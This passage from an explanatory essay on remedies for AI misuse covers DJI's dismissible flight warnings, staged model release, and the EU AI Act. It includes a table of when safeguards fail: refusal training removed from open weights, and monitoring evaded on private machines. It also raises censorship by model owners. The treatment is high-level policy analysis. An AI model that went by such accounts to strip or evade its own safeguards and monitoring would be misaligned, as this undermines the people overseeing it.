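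The drone maker DJI used to block flights in restricted zones, such as those near airports. In January 2025, it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, explaining that the operator bears the final responsibility. This reasoning is similar to the objection about policing. A smuggler will ignore the warning, though a determined one could already have avoided the blocks by building a drone without them. The blocks could also delay a rescue team or a photographer who had permission to fly.

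The most drastic remedy is to withhold the system, or to release it only to some people. CFG's *Beyond the binary* recommends opening models in stages, as evidence accumulates that their developers can manage the risks. OpenAI did something like this in 2019, when it released increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months.

Delaying a release gives defenders time to prepare, but honest users go without the product in the meantime, and the benefit lasts only until a competitor releases something similar. Delay makes the most sense for open weights because the developer can't undo the release. With a closed model, a developer can start with a few customers and withdraw access if something goes wrong.

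### When the weights are public or the owner is the misuser

Several remedies depend on a company controlling the misuser's access to the model. They stop working when anyone can run a private copy, or when the company itself is the misuser.

| Remedy | Once the weights are public | When the misuser is the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Mostly lasts, though a misuser can supply the missing information | Fails if the owner trained the model, but may hold if the owner only bought it |
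| Training the model to refuse | Fails, because anyone can train the refusals out | Fails if the owner controls the weights |
| Access limits and identity checks | Fail | Fail, because the owner decides who has access |
| Monitoring | Fails on private computers, but can work where another company hosts the model | Fails unless an outsider does it |
| Limits in a physical product | Last in products already sold, but people can build others without them | Fail if the owner can remove them |
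| Declining to release | Too late | Fails, because the owner still has the system |
| Defences outside the system, such as calling the grandchild back | Work | Work against some fraud, but hardly against a state that watches its citizens |

For open models, the remaining options are filtering, deciding whether to release the model, and defences outside the system. The more easily people can undo a safeguard, the more the decision to release should depend on what the model can do without it.

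Safeguards can even make misuse by a model's owner worse. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that whoever controls a model can use the same techniques to suppress information. Filtering the training data takes great expertise and computing power, but changing the rules that a running model follows takes little of either. For example, a government could use the method that makes a chatbot refuse questions about explosives to block questions about an opposition party.

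Remedies for misuse by a system's owner therefore have to come from somebody else. A supplier can refuse to sell to a particular agency, a court can inspect its records, and an employee can report the misuse. The law can also ban a use, whoever owns the system. The EU AI Act, for example, bans emotion recognition in workplaces, with few exceptions.

The Act may also apply to the employer who uses the log from a face-recognition door to find union members. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, and evaluating workers' behaviour is a high-risk use. From December 2027, such an employer would probably have to assess the risks of the new use. The employer would make that assessment itself, so the workers would need a regulator, a court or their union to check it.
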